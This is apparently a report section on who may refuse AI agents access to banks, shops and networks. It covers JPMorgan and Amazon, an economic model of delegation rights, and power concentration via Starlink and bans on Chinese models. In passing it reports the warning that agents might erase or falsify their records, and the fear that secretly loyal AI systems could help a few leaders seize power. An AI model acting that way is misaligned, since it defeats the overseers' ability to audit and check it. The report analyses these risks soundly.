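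JPMorgan uses a milder safeguard for reading accounts. An agent can see some data, such as balances, through Plaid or another approved connector, but cannot send money. For payments, the bank could issue each agent its own credential, with a spending cap and a list of approved payees. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that Bank of America is already writing liability rules with agent developers. JPMorgan says it is committed to secure connections for agents but has set no date for letting them act in accounts.

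JPMorgan gave public notice of its position, but the reports describe no way for an agent provider to appeal if it thinks it has met the bank's concerns. Paying for access doesn't seem to exempt a provider from the ban. The bank has moved to charge data firms such as Plaid for access, but that access doesn't let agents move money.

What JPMorgan's ban covers also suggests that security is a large part of the reason for it. A bank that cared only about deposits would let agents pay the electricity bill but stop them from moving savings to a competitor, whereas JPMorgan blocks both. It also lets an agent read a balance and advise its user to move the money, so the ban does little to protect deposits from a customer who takes that advice.

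The bank's new customer agreement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, fits its safety argument less well. It will treat customers who give an agent access as having authorised everything the agent does. If the bank can pass the losses to customers, it has less reason to build safer access. The security case justifies refusing shared passwords and, for now, unsupervised payments. That case weakens the longer JPMorgan expands its own tool without offering a safe route for access.

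### Amazon

Amazon says it blocks Muse because Meta never said that Muse would visit the store, the agent doesn't identify itself, and it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Muse can use a saved login without seeing it, which answers part of the last complaint. The demand for identification is reasonable, because a shop that can't recognise an agent can't limit it or investigate its mistakes.

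But Amazon also refuses agents that identify themselves. On 22 September 2026, it was using its robots.txt file to ask 99 named agents, including Google's shopping agent and OpenAI's training crawler, to stay off the entire site. Amazon therefore can't fairly present anonymity as the decisive problem. Its policy also gives agent providers a reason to hide their agents' identities, as Perplexity did.

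Amazon partly follows the rules it sets for other companies' agents. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026) reports that Buy for Me, an Amazon feature that purchases from other brands' websites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Amazon holds others to a stricter standard, citing food delivery apps and online travel agencies, where it says businesses must opt in before anyone takes orders on their behalf. Under that standard, Buy for Me would need each brand's agreement in advance. Even so, Buy for Me leaves when asked, which Meta refused to do.

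Milder safeguards are easier to imagine for a shop than for a bank. Amazon could let identified agents search and compare products but not see order histories, and have shoppers approve purchases on its own page. Southwest does something similar with ChatGPT. If an agent orders the wrong product, the customer can usually return it.

Amazon has a good record of giving notice. It contacted Perplexity repeatedly over almost a year before suing, and it asked Meta to withdraw before blocking Muse. There is no sign of an appeal to anyone outside Amazon.

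It is not yet known whether Amazon would give a paying partner's agent access. The Decoder's *Amazon gets court order blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* notes that Amazon has invested in OpenAI, but Amazon has blocked OpenAI's agents too. Meta is also a partner, since people can buy Amazon products inside Facebook and Instagram, but that hasn't gained access for Muse. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in April that the company was talking to agent providers to find an arrangement that works for everyone. If Amazon reaches a deal with one of them, terms requiring identification, limited access to accounts and responsibility for mistakes would support its stated reasons, while terms that mainly give it a share of the revenue or guarantee its adverts a place would support Perplexity's account.

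On current evidence, Amazon's security reasons justify requiring agents to identify themselves and stay out of sensitive account pages, but not banning every outside agent. The rest of the block probably has more to do with advertising and control of the customer.

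## Who should have the right to refuse an agent

Judging Amazon's and JPMorgan's reasons took a lot of evidence and produced mixed answers. No authority could do this for every platform and agent, so it would help to settle in advance who decides whether an agent gets access. In the United States the platform usually decides, because the Ninth Circuit's August ruling left Amazon free to block any agent it can recognise.

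Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, compare that position with two alternatives:

- Under platform control, the platform may refuse any agent.
- Under user control, the platform must admit any agent that the account holder has authorised.
- Under certified delegation, the platform must admit an authorised agent that has met a checkable safety standard, and may refuse any other.

The narrow right they have in mind lets an account holder use software to do what she could already do by hand. The agent acts in her name and can do only what her account allows, and she can withdraw permission at any time. A traveller could have an agent change a United ticket, but the agent would have no right to copy United's fares or bypass its security, and United wouldn't have to build an API. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would give users of large platforms a similar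 right and set rules for authenticating the agent.

### Hold-up

An agent provider has to do a lot of work before its agent can reliably handle the fare rules, seat maps and error pages involved in changing tickets on United's site, and much of that work is useless at another airline. Once the provider has done this work, United can threaten to block the agent unless the provider hands over most of the income. A provider that expects this problem, which economists call hold-up, will do less of the work in the first place, even if both companies would have gained from it.

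Hold-up can hurt the platform too, because it loses the business that a better agent would have brought. a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of a venture capital firm, summarises a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita of the University of Chicago in which a platform raises its fees once a content producer is locked in. The producer expects this and sometimes doesn't invest. The platform's profits can rise if it gives producers a veto over fee changes.

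### How the gains are divided

In Zhang and Xu's model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each choose how much to invest before they bargain over the proceeds. The user's investment is the effort of setting up and supervising the agent. The provider's covers both the agent's skill and its compliance with safety rules, and the platform's covers security and infrastructure. Their joint output is

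V = B · i_U^αU · i_A^αA · i_P^αP

where each i is one party's investment, each α measures how strongly output responds to it, and B sets the scale. Because the terms multiply, each party's investment makes the others' more valuable. The agent also creates risk, K = ρ0/(1 + ρ1·i_A), which starts at ρ0 and falls as the provider invests. A higher ρ1 makes it fall faster.

Zhang and Xu split the surplus among the three parties by the Shapley value. If the parties join one at a time, each adds some amount to what those already there can earn together. That amount depends on the order in which they join, so each party receives the average of what it adds across all six possible orders. A party that the others can easily do without receives little.

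Suppose each investment is 1 and B is 10, so the three together produce 10, ignoring risk, which would subtract 0.05. The user and the platform can earn 6 without the agent, as when the traveller changes the ticket by hand. The agent provider and the platform can earn 3 without the user's effort, for example through an assistant built into the platform. No party can earn anything alone.

What the user and agent can earn without the platform depends on who holds the right to refuse. Under platform control they earn nothing, because the platform blocks them. Under user control they can carry on through an ordinary browser, less efficiently. Zhang and Xu set the efficiency of this route, λ, at 0.25, which gives 2.5. The platform's average then changes as follows:

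| Order of arrival | Platform adds, if it can refuse | Platform adds, if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| User, agent, platform | 10 | 7.5 |
| Agent, user, platform | 10 | 7.5 |
| User, platform, agent | 6 | 6 |
| Agent, platform, user | 3 | 3 |
| Platform first (two orders) | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the six orders | 4.83 | 4.00 |

The platform loses about 0.83. The user gains 0.42, which is one-sixth of 2.5, because the user joins the agent before the platform arrives in one order out of six. The agent provider gains the same amount for the same reason. The total is still 10, so the new right only moves money among the three. It creates value only if it changes how much they invest.

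At these values, one more unit of investment by the provider would add about 3.03 to the total and cost the provider 1.20. Under platform control, the provider would receive 1.16 of that gain, so it would invest slightly less than 1. Under user control, it would receive 1.29 and invest slightly more. In both cases, most of the gain goes to the other two parties, and the provider invests far less than would be best for all three together.

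### What the simulation found

Zhang and Xu then let all three parties choose their investments. They set αU at 0.20, αA at 0.30 and αP at 0.25, so output responds most to the agent provider's investment. They define welfare as output minus risk and investment costs. The totals below are theirs, but the division between the parties comes from solving their equations with the same parameters.

| Rule | User | Agent provider | Platform | Total welfare |
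|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | 3.03 | 1.31 | 4.44 | 8.78 |
| User control | 3.51 | 1.76 | 3.72 | 8.99 |
| Certified delegation | 4.21 | 1.18 | 4.47 | 9.86 |
| Ideal investment by all three | | | | 10.90 |

User control barely helps. Certified delegation closes about half the gap between platform control and the ideal, because the provider has to invest 1.96 to qualify, compared with 1.01 under platform control. The platform ends up about as well off as it was with its veto, because it gets a smaller share of a larger total.

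The certification result depends on how strict the standard is. Zhang and Xu tested maximum permitted risks from 0.003 to 0.149, and certification beat both alternatives only between 0.022 and 0.047, about 17% of that range. The provider meets a looser standard without extra effort, so the result is the same as under user control. With a stricter standard, the burden of compliance outweighs its benefit.

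Welfare peaks at a standard of 0.0305, but Zhang and Xu acknowledge that the provider wouldn't choose to meet it without help. They suggest subsidies, lower access fees or liability credits. By their equations, the provider would meet a standard of about 0.033 without that help if certification itself were free, and total welfare would fall only to about 9.83.

### How far to trust the numbers

Zhang and Xu chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from a real platform. They also tried 14 variants, and platform control reduced the provider's investment in all of them, while certification beat both alternatives in 13. These results are reassuring about the equations, but they can't show whether the equations describe United or Amazon.

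A bigger problem is that most of the gain from certified delegation comes from forcing up investment. If the platform kept its veto and a regulator required the provider to invest 1.96, the equations would give total welfare of about 9.78. That is 1.00 more than under platform control, while certified delegation adds 1.08, so moving the right to refuse accounts for only 0.08. The protected right still matters because it compensates the provider for complying. Without it, the provider's payoff would drop to 0.64 and it might leave the market.

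The model also uses one number for both the provider's skill and its safety. A real certificate might require activity logs, spending limits and a quick way to withdraw permission, none of which makes an agent better at finding a seat. In the simulation, risk falls only from about 0.05 to 0.03, so nearly all the gain comes from more capable agents. A certificate that covered only safety might produce much less of that gain.

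Zhang and Xu also leave out a serious drawback of open access. In their equations, losing the veto never weakens a platform's reason to invest, because what the user and agent can earn without its cooperation doesn't depend on the platform's quality. In practice, a better website also helps an agent that uses it uninvited, so the website's owner may decide not to pay for improvements. Before AI agents were in use, Ezrielev and Marquez (2021) made the related argument in *Interoperability* that forcing digital platforms to interoperate may harm both competition and innovation.

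The model treats the user and the agent provider as allies against the platform, but an agent may also serve the aims of developers, platforms and advertisers. Stocker and Lehr (2025) call these parties "shadow principals" in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*. Meta plans to take a cut of Muse's transactions, so a right that strengthens Muse against a shop may benefit Meta more than the shopper.

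The simulation also assumes that the certifier is neutral and measures risk exactly. If its measurements had a typical error of 0.01 and it wanted to be 95% sure that an agent met the 0.0305 standard, the agent's true risk would have to be about 0.014, well below the range in which certification works. The provider would then give up on certification, and the platform would regain its veto. A certifier that knew its margin of error could compensate by announcing a looser standard.

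### Other answers to the same problem

Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, agrees that hold-up discourages investment but proposes a different remedy for platforms that host other companies' agents, such as agent marketplaces. The platform can still raise its fees or remove an unsafe agent, but developers can take their workflows, verified track record and authorised data elsewhere. This leaves the platform some flexibility that a promise about fees would remove. It works only if another platform accepts the record, and each platform may wait for the other to do so first.

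Xie also finds that a platform tends to be too closed when opening up would only shift business to its rivals, and that it can be too open when moving agents between platforms duplicates costs or creates security risks that others bear. An exit right protects investment where there are substitutes, but it would do little for the traveller with a United ticket, because a good record of changing United tickets is worth little at Delta. A right of access matters most at a chokepoint like this one.

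*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows why a platform's choice may not suit its users. It models a shopping platform that earns commission on two products, while AI can also buy a third elsewhere. The AI design the platform prefers can help both the platform and shoppers, hurt both, or help one at the other's expense, compared with the platform's best arrangement without AI. The platform in the model can't block outside agents, but one that could would have no reason to put shoppers' gains ahead of its own losses.

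Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, start from the user's right to delegate and put the burden of proof on the platform. The platform could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, by the mildest measure that works, and only if the restriction did more good than harm. Its evidence could come from safety tests as well as actual incidents. Preventing fraud, limiting server load and protecting other people's privacy would count as reasons, but protecting a competitive position would not. They think protecting advertising revenue might not count either, since people can already use ad blockers.

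One objection is that platforms can stop people from sharing accounts with friends. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend might otherwise have paid for an account, whereas an agent is never a potential customer. This reply is sound for a subscription service but weaker for a shop that sells advertising, where the agent replaces a visitor who would have seen the adverts and the agent provider may also earn a commission.

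Their approach, which would make platforms justify each restriction with evidence, would suit small agent providers better than certification, which they might not be able to afford. In Zhang and Xu's model, the providers with the lowest compliance costs certify and the rest stay out, so an expensive standard could leave the market to companies like Meta and OpenAI. But under an evidence requirement, platforms would have to admit unfamiliar agents before anyone had tested them, and a bank could suffer large losses before it had the evidence to restrict one.

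Economists haven't yet measured the size of these effects. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to cut the cost of searching and making contracts but also to cause congestion and obscure prices. They call the net effect on welfare an empirical question.

### Where the platform should keep its veto

In Zhang and Xu's model, the case for platform control is strongest when the platform's infrastructure creates most of the value and when agents put others at risk. They compared user and platform control while varying how much output depends on the agent and on the platform. User control did better in 54% of cases, and platform control in the rest. For this test they raised the starting risk from 0.15 to 0.50 and assumed that only 15% of the provider's investment went into safety.

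They also ran two simulations loosely based on real disputes. In a shopping setting like Amazon's, user control did better than platform control by about 1% of the market's assumed annual value. In a messaging setting like WeChat's, the difference was about 0.2%. Certified delegation did better than either in both settings.

The messaging result probably understates the case for a veto. In the model, any harm is small compared with output and falls on the user, agent provider and platform. In a real group chat, other members may bear most of the harm, and nobody represents them in the bargaining.

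The right to refuse should therefore depend on the task more than on the company:

| Task | Who should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing fares or prices | The user, within a limit on requests | A mistake costs little and affects nobody else |
| Buying or changing a ticket | The user, if the agent has a certificate | The loss is limited, and the customer can confirm the purchase |
| Sending money to a new payee | The bank, until a safe route and liability rules exist | The customer may never get the money back |
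| Reading or answering a group chat | The platform, unless the agent can avoid other members' data | The other members haven't agreed |

The request limit in the first row is needed because platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent handling one query can generate 20 times a human visitor's traffic. Even for the first two rows, a security service that hosts many small sites may have good reason to restrict agents that its customers can't check. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) describes other benefits of closed systems, such as filtering out fraudulent agents and insuring users against mistakes. A platform that pays for its partners' mistakes has a stronger claim to choose those partners.

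### Who would issue the certificates

Zhang and Xu consider three kinds of certifier. A platform knows its own systems best but could write the standard to keep out rivals. A government agency would have more authority and less reason to favour anyone, but it would probably update its rules too slowly. Independent auditors could test agents against published requirements while a public body handled appeals and conflicts of interest. This last arrangement seems best wherever the platform has a competing agent, as Amazon and JPMorgan do. Cloudflare's list of signed agents is closer to certification by a platform, since one company sets the conditions and decides who meets them.

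A certificate should cover particular tasks, so permission to compare products wouldn't include permission to pay for them, and it should need renewal. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) asks whether agents should be able to trade their records, and whether one accidental breach should exclude an agent for good. It also warns that agents might erase or falsify their records if record-keeping is weak. Zhang and Xu would let platforms suspend a certified agent in an emergency, but only for a limited time and with logged reasons. The provider could fix the problem, appeal and apply again.

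The rules would also have to anticipate that platforms may demand proof that a human is present. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that they will start doing so because agents acting for users look increasingly like any other automated traffic. A platform could then formally accept certified agents but require a face scan at every step. Requiring a person to confirm a large payment is reasonable, but requiring confirmation for a price search would defeat the purpose of the right to use an agent.

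*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) raises the same difficulty for companies that supply AI models. It favours rules on suppliers' conduct over breaking them up, and would let them limit access for safety reasons if authorities can tell those limits from commercial exclusion. For an agent that rents its model from a competitor, protection from such exclusion could matter as much as access to the airline's website.

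Liability has to follow the same division of control. Zhang and Xu would make the agent provider responsible when its agent exceeds the user's instructions, the platform responsible for excluding certified agents arbitrarily, and the user responsible for knowingly misusing an agent. JPMorgan's new customer agreement instead treats everything an agent does as authorised by the customer. Under Zhang and Xu's proposal, a customer whose agent paid the wrong person against instructions would have a claim against the agent provider.

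## Whether control over access could become political or catastrophic power

The reasons given so far for limiting a platform's veto are economic, namely that agent providers invest too little and users lose some of the benefit. Critics of concentrated control have a larger worry, which is that firms able to decide which agents get through, or governments able to command those firms, could gain political power. Their argument has five steps, each depending on the one before.

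| Step | Observed by early December 2026 | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| People and organisations come to depend on agents | Some companies would need months to replace an AI model | Ordinary people can't manage their affairs without an agent |
| Agents depend on a few access points | True of some clouds, and of satellite links at the Ukrainian front | True of most everyday tasks |
| The owners, or a government, can exclude selectively | Networks exclude by agent, account, place and speed | Exclusion of people for their political views |
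| The exclusion is hard to see or reverse | A military restriction has lasted weeks without anyone admitting to it | Lasting exclusion that nobody notices |
| Economic control becomes political control | Limits on a private network have affected a war | An agent provider coerces a government or sways an election |

### Dependence on agents

The fullest recent version of the argument is the Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (November 2026). Colville, a co-author, starts from the products that large firms already own. Google's assistant can draw on 29 such products, including Android, Gmail and Maps, and Microsoft's can draw on 18, so neither company has to build a user base from scratch.

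If one or two firms come to dominate, Colville expects them to charge each shopper a different price based on the data that shopper's agent has collected. He thinks this dominance could also lead to political power in two ways. People already ask assistants about politics, so whoever controls the assistant influences which news they see. And if people reach shops and essential services mainly through one agent, its owner could use the threat of exclusion to get its way. In Colville's account, a few private firms "or states with influence over them" would hold this control. Von Thun adds that many agents making the same purchases or investments at once could destabilise markets.

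Consumers barely depend on agents so far. Agents place a tiny share of Uber's orders, and if United or JPMorgan refuses a customer's agent, the customer can still log in by hand. Von Thun concedes that the market is still competitive and that many of the harms are only beginning to emerge. *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper* (Sine, 2026) cites a forecast from the consultancy Bain that agents will be involved in hundreds of billions of dollars of US online shopping by 2030. But that figure includes purchases that agents merely "influenced", which people could have made without them.

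Organisations can become dependent much faster. By May 2022, about three months after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's military communications relied mainly on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. For consumers, the main warning sign would be losing the option to do things without an AI agent. If an airline closes its phone lines because most customers use AI agents, refusing a traveller's agent will harm the traveller far more than it does now.

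### Open protocols and the firm in the middle

Sine, an executive at the domain name company GoDaddy, thinks open standards can prevent a few firms from controlling agents' access to businesses. The Domain Name System lets a browser find any website without the browser maker's permission, and an open Agent Name Service could similarly let any agent find any business. GoDaddy might profit from such a registry, but the web is an encouraging precedent.

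Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Going Headless?* that open standards don't remove the power of the firm that coordinates the work. They study companies that sell specialised AI software for fields such as accounting and law and connect it to a general-purpose agent. If one of these companies sells a tool that checks tax returns, the agent provider can build its own. It can also change which tool its agent tries first, so that the company's software still works but rarely gets used. Where the data terms allow it, the provider can train its own model on the requests and answers until the model can imitate the tool.

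The provider can do all of this without a contract with the software company, because it only needs to control the point where customers ask for work. Hydari and Muzaffar conclude that the interface is portable but the economic position may not be.

Hydari and Muzaffar's weakest mechanism is learning from customers' data, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI exclude business customers' data from training by default. Hydari and Muzaffar acknowledge this, but point out that the provider can still see which tools fail and which answers customers correct. They cite the ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 and later withdrew, as an example of a provider changing the rules by itself. The withdrawal shows that OpenAI had the power to drop its partners, but not that it meant to harm a rival.

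They also identify a limit on this power. An agent provider can't easily take over work that requires a licensed professional's signature or a record that a regulator will accept. Banks, hospitals and auditors would therefore probably keep some bargaining power, and anyone using agents to control essential services would have to overcome their resistance. News has less protection, because an agent provider could change which newspaper its agent reads first without anyone's signature, and few readers would notice. According to InfoCom's summary of the BEREC draft, AI answers may already concentrate attention on relatively few sources.

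### States that control network hubs

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) explains how states exploit the hubs of international networks. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs because each new member wants to connect where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through the hub and cut others off from it. The paper calls these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

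One main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between the world's banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Iran had no equally good substitute, and the banks that still used SWIFT had little reason to leave.

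If a widely used personal agent runs in its provider's cloud, as Muse and Dots do, a government with authority over the provider could watch the agent's users and also cut them off. Von Thun warns that governments could use such data to spy on people or blackmail them, but neither he nor Colville cites a case in which a government has done so through an agent.

EU leaders already see their dependence on American technology in general as a potential weak point, much like their reliance on American military hardware, according to *Digital Sovereignty in Europe Rests on Antitrust Battles Against US Tech* (Scott, 2026).

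In Farrell and Newman's account, it is fairly clear that the state is in charge, but in Ukraine the company and the government each say the other made the decision.

### Starlink in Ukraine

The use of Starlink terminals on Ukrainian and Russian drones is a useful test because one company's network settings determined which machines could operate. The terminals aren't AI agents, though, and human pilots steer most of those drones. *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, gives much of the history. Starshield is the military-grade version of Starlink.

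| Date | Change | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | Connections drop around Crimea, stopping Ukrainian naval drones | SpaceX |
| 2024 | Starshield arrives, without limits over occupied regions | SpaceX, in a deal with the US government |
| February 2026 | Only registered terminals work, and only Ukraine's Starshield accounts work at speed | Ukraine asked for the register, and SpaceX enforces it |
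| 14 October 2026 | Starshield cuts out on fast-moving drones | Disputed |
| 24 October 2026 | Normal speeds return | Disputed |
| Early November 2026 | A cap of about 160 km/h returns | Disputed |

The February change was a response to Russian forces mounting Starlink on attack drones, which made the drones hard to jam. Ukraine's government adopted a "whitelist" of approved terminals, and SpaceX blocked all others. Civilians could register at a public service centre, businesses online and soldiers through a military system, according to UNN's *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals*. SpaceX also disconnected terminals moving above a certain speed. Reports of that limit range from 72 to 90 km/h.

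Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) explains that special accounts identified Ukraine's military users and exempted them from the speed limit. The Starshield terminals in Ukraine use the same satellites and receivers as household Starlink, so a fast drone's connection depended on an account setting.

On the night of 13 October, many of the exempted drones lost their connection too. TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) reports that the cap barely affected units with stationary terminals, but that Ukraine's mid-range strike drones fly at about twice that speed. Drones that intercept Russia's jet-powered attack drones need a connection at 450 km/h or more. By late November, the cap applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to military sources in the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied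 territories*. They said that some missions had very high drone losses and others were cancelled. In The Economist's view, the danger to Ukraine's air defence is real, though Ukraine may be exaggerating it for political effect.

There are several accounts of who ordered the October cap:

- Musk says that the US government owns and controls Starshield and sets any limits.
- Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, says that decisions about Starlink's speed and access belong to Musk.
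- The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, a Reuters story, cites two US officials and a Western official. A senior US official denied that the president had made any such request.
- Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal story, says that Musk ordered the cap and that Trump later asked him to lift it.
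- SpaceX told Ukraine's Defence Ministry that it had imposed no restrictions and blamed a technical fault.

The Economist's source in the US government adds that the order bypassed the Pentagon, which then sent SpaceX a notice of non-compliance. The Pentagon's inspector general has declined to investigate, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Pentagon refuses to probe Starlink, Starshield restrictions in Ukraine*. The evidence shows that only a handful of people, none of them in Ukraine, could have made the decision, but not which of them did.

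The motive is also uncertain. The cap began while Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries. But Kirill Lyukov, who works on drones for a Ukrainian charity, told Militarnyi that Starlink doesn't work for Ukraine over Russia, so the cap couldn't have protected the refineries directly. Some people think the cap is meant to extract concessions in peace talks. Whatever the reason, a private network's settings now follow a front line, and President Zelensky says this amounts to partly recognising that the occupied territories aren't Ukraine's.

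Pilots noticed the cap within hours because their drones crashed, but finding someone who could lift it was much harder. A backlash that included US lawmakers helped restore full speed for about two weeks. A start-up couldn't expect lawmakers to intervene if its agent lost access, and it might not notice if the agent only became a little slower or less reliable.

Ukraine has substitutes, but not for everyday use. It used the Israeli satellite provider HiSKY in a November attack on the bridge to Crimea, but HiSKY needs specialists on each mission. The European network OneWeb is smaller and its terminals cost more. Drone makers often have to take drones back to the factory to fit another system. The EU's satellite network isn't due until 2029. SpaceX may lose business because foreign militaries are reconsidering their contracts, but that won't help Ukraine this winter.

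### Barring Chinese models from American systems

A government can also exclude an AI model by telling others not to use it. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairs recommend banning these models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The recommendations are not law, but a federal order made public in October already bars one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, from civilian agencies' systems.

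In the joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars.

The companies that the committees studied already rely on Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that these models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimates that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months. The chairs are right that a ban is least disruptive before companies depend on what it bans.

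The committees' evidence of danger is thinner. They say that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may have hidden flaws. No test could refute the claim, either. Some companies also use milder safeguards. DoorDash treats the models' outputs as untrusted and verifies the files, and Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. The committees accept that hosting models there substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China.

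Chinese developers have less power over these companies than SpaceX has over Ukraine. Airbnb and DoorDash have no contract with them and have paid them nothing. Alibaba could stop publishing new versions of its Qwen models, but the copies on Airbnb's servers would keep working. The US government could remove the models from much of the economy through its contracts and its rules for infrastructure.

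Political pressure may influence companies even without a law. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, a coding tool built partly on a Chinese model, told the committees it would explore phasing such models out because of geopolitical risk. SpaceX bought Cursor in August and develops its own Grok models, so it also has a commercial reason to switch.

The chairs also want a national programme to build American open-weight models. If those models arrive before a ban, companies can switch to them and still run a model that its supplier can't turn off. If the ban comes first, many will probably move to closed American models, which can cost up to 30 times as much and whose owners could later refuse to serve them.

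### What could break the chain

Competing gatekeepers limit one another's power. Amazon refuses Muse, but several of its competitors admit it. In The Journal's *Could an AI agent work for you*, Dempsey expects a market like streaming, where people need several subscriptions to watch their favourite shows. That would be annoying and expensive, but a company that controls one of five partial networks has far less political influence than one that controls the only network. Competition protects less against a government, because the largest agent providers are nearly all American and one order from Washington could reach all of them.

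Agents can also switch models. etailment's *Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites research by the economist Mert Demirer and others that found the choice of models growing rapidly, prices falling sharply and no single model dominating every use. But it notes that switching gets harder as companies build their processes and data around one model. The agents may be harder to leave than the models they are built on, as von Thun argues.

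Open-weight models further limit any one supplier's power. In August 2026, 60 percent of American usage on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter attracts customers who want a choice of models, so its figures may overstate the use of open-weight models in the wider economy, but they also leave out companies that run models on their own machines. Open weights don't limit the power of platforms, because an agent that runs entirely on the traveller's laptop still needs United to grant it access.

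*Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, a report from Tilburg University, treats platforms shutting out agents as the more immediate danger and agents becoming gatekeepers as the more distant one. The evidence so far fits that ordering. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) gives reasons to think agents could still become gatekeepers: platform companies can buy or obstruct newcomers, and users may prefer an agent from a company they already know. It predicted that the first successful agents would belong to platforms or companies trying to become platforms, which describes Muse, Copilot and Dots well.

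### How far this is from a catastrophe

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover, for example under a totalitarian government that nobody could remove. It classes concentration of power as a systemic risk, a kind that can build up without anyone intending the result.

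The Starlink restrictions fall far short of this. Even if they endangered everyone in Ukraine, that would be less than 1% of the world's population, and whoever imposed them could lift them at any time.

To seize power, a gatekeeper would also need more than control over access. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. They fear that AI could replace those people, especially if a few leaders have exclusive access to the most capable systems or if the systems are secretly loyal to them. Deciding which agents may enter a website doesn't replace soldiers or officials, but it could make resistance harder if opponents' payments, messages and agents stopped working while the government's continued.

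If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of happening once the previous one had, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. At 80% a step, it would have about a 33% chance. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and plausible guesses give very different answers, so no single figure deserves much trust. A catastrophe would need at least one more step, the loss of any means of recovery, so it is less likely than political abuse. But serious harm doesn't require the full chain; in Ukraine, one army's dependence on one network was enough.

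### One strong off-switch or several weaker ones

The same control point can be used to exclude an honest user or to stop a dangerous machine. *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the February whitelist, a Ukrainian adviser said Russian command had collapsed, though a Russian military blog said backup radios still worked. Some Ukrainian positions also lost their connections. The block was effective because Russia had no good substitute for Starlink, and the October cap hurt Ukraine because it had none either.

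The same trade-off applies to AI agents. A cloud provider can shut down the machine running an agent that is attacking a hospital. If the attacker runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no cloud or model supplier can stop the attack.

The trade-off depends on how the control points are arranged. Suppose each check wrongly admits a dangerous agent 5% of the time and wrongly or abusively excludes an honest user 5% of the time, independently of the others. An agent may have to pass several checks in a row, such as the cloud, the website's security, the login and the payment. At each one, it may have a choice of providers and need only one to admit it.

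| Arrangement | Dangerous agent gets through | Honest user is shut out |
|---|---|---|
| One check, one provider | 5% | 5% |
| One check, choice of five providers | 23% | 0.00003% |
| Four checks in a row, one provider each | 0.0006% | 19% |
| Four checks in a row, choice of two providers each | 0.009% | 1% |

With one check, adding providers protects honest users but gives a dangerous agent more chances to get through. With one provider for each check, adding checks makes it harder for a dangerous agent to get through but leaves honest users less protected. Several checks with a choice of providers at each do better than the single off-switch on both counts. An attacker who avoids the cloud check by using a downloaded model is about ten times as likely to get through, but the chance is still only about 0.09%.

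Real checks aren't independent, so the true gains are smaller. An agent that fools one website by resembling an ordinary customer will probably fool the next, and a government may be able to order every provider to refuse the same person. It would be harder for one government to command providers in different countries. Providers could also warn one another about dangerous agents, but if they all had to obey the same warning list, whoever ran it could again cut off any agent everywhere, so each provider needs the right to overrule a warning.

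A single switch may still be worth having where an attack could kill people before several providers had time to respond. It then matters how its owner uses it. Ukraine's government adopted the whitelist in a public resolution, its defence minister gave the reasons, and owners of legitimate terminals knew how to register. By contrast, seven weeks after the October cap began, nobody had explained it or accepted responsibility for it, and Ukraine didn't know when it would end.

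## Restoring withdrawn access through competition law

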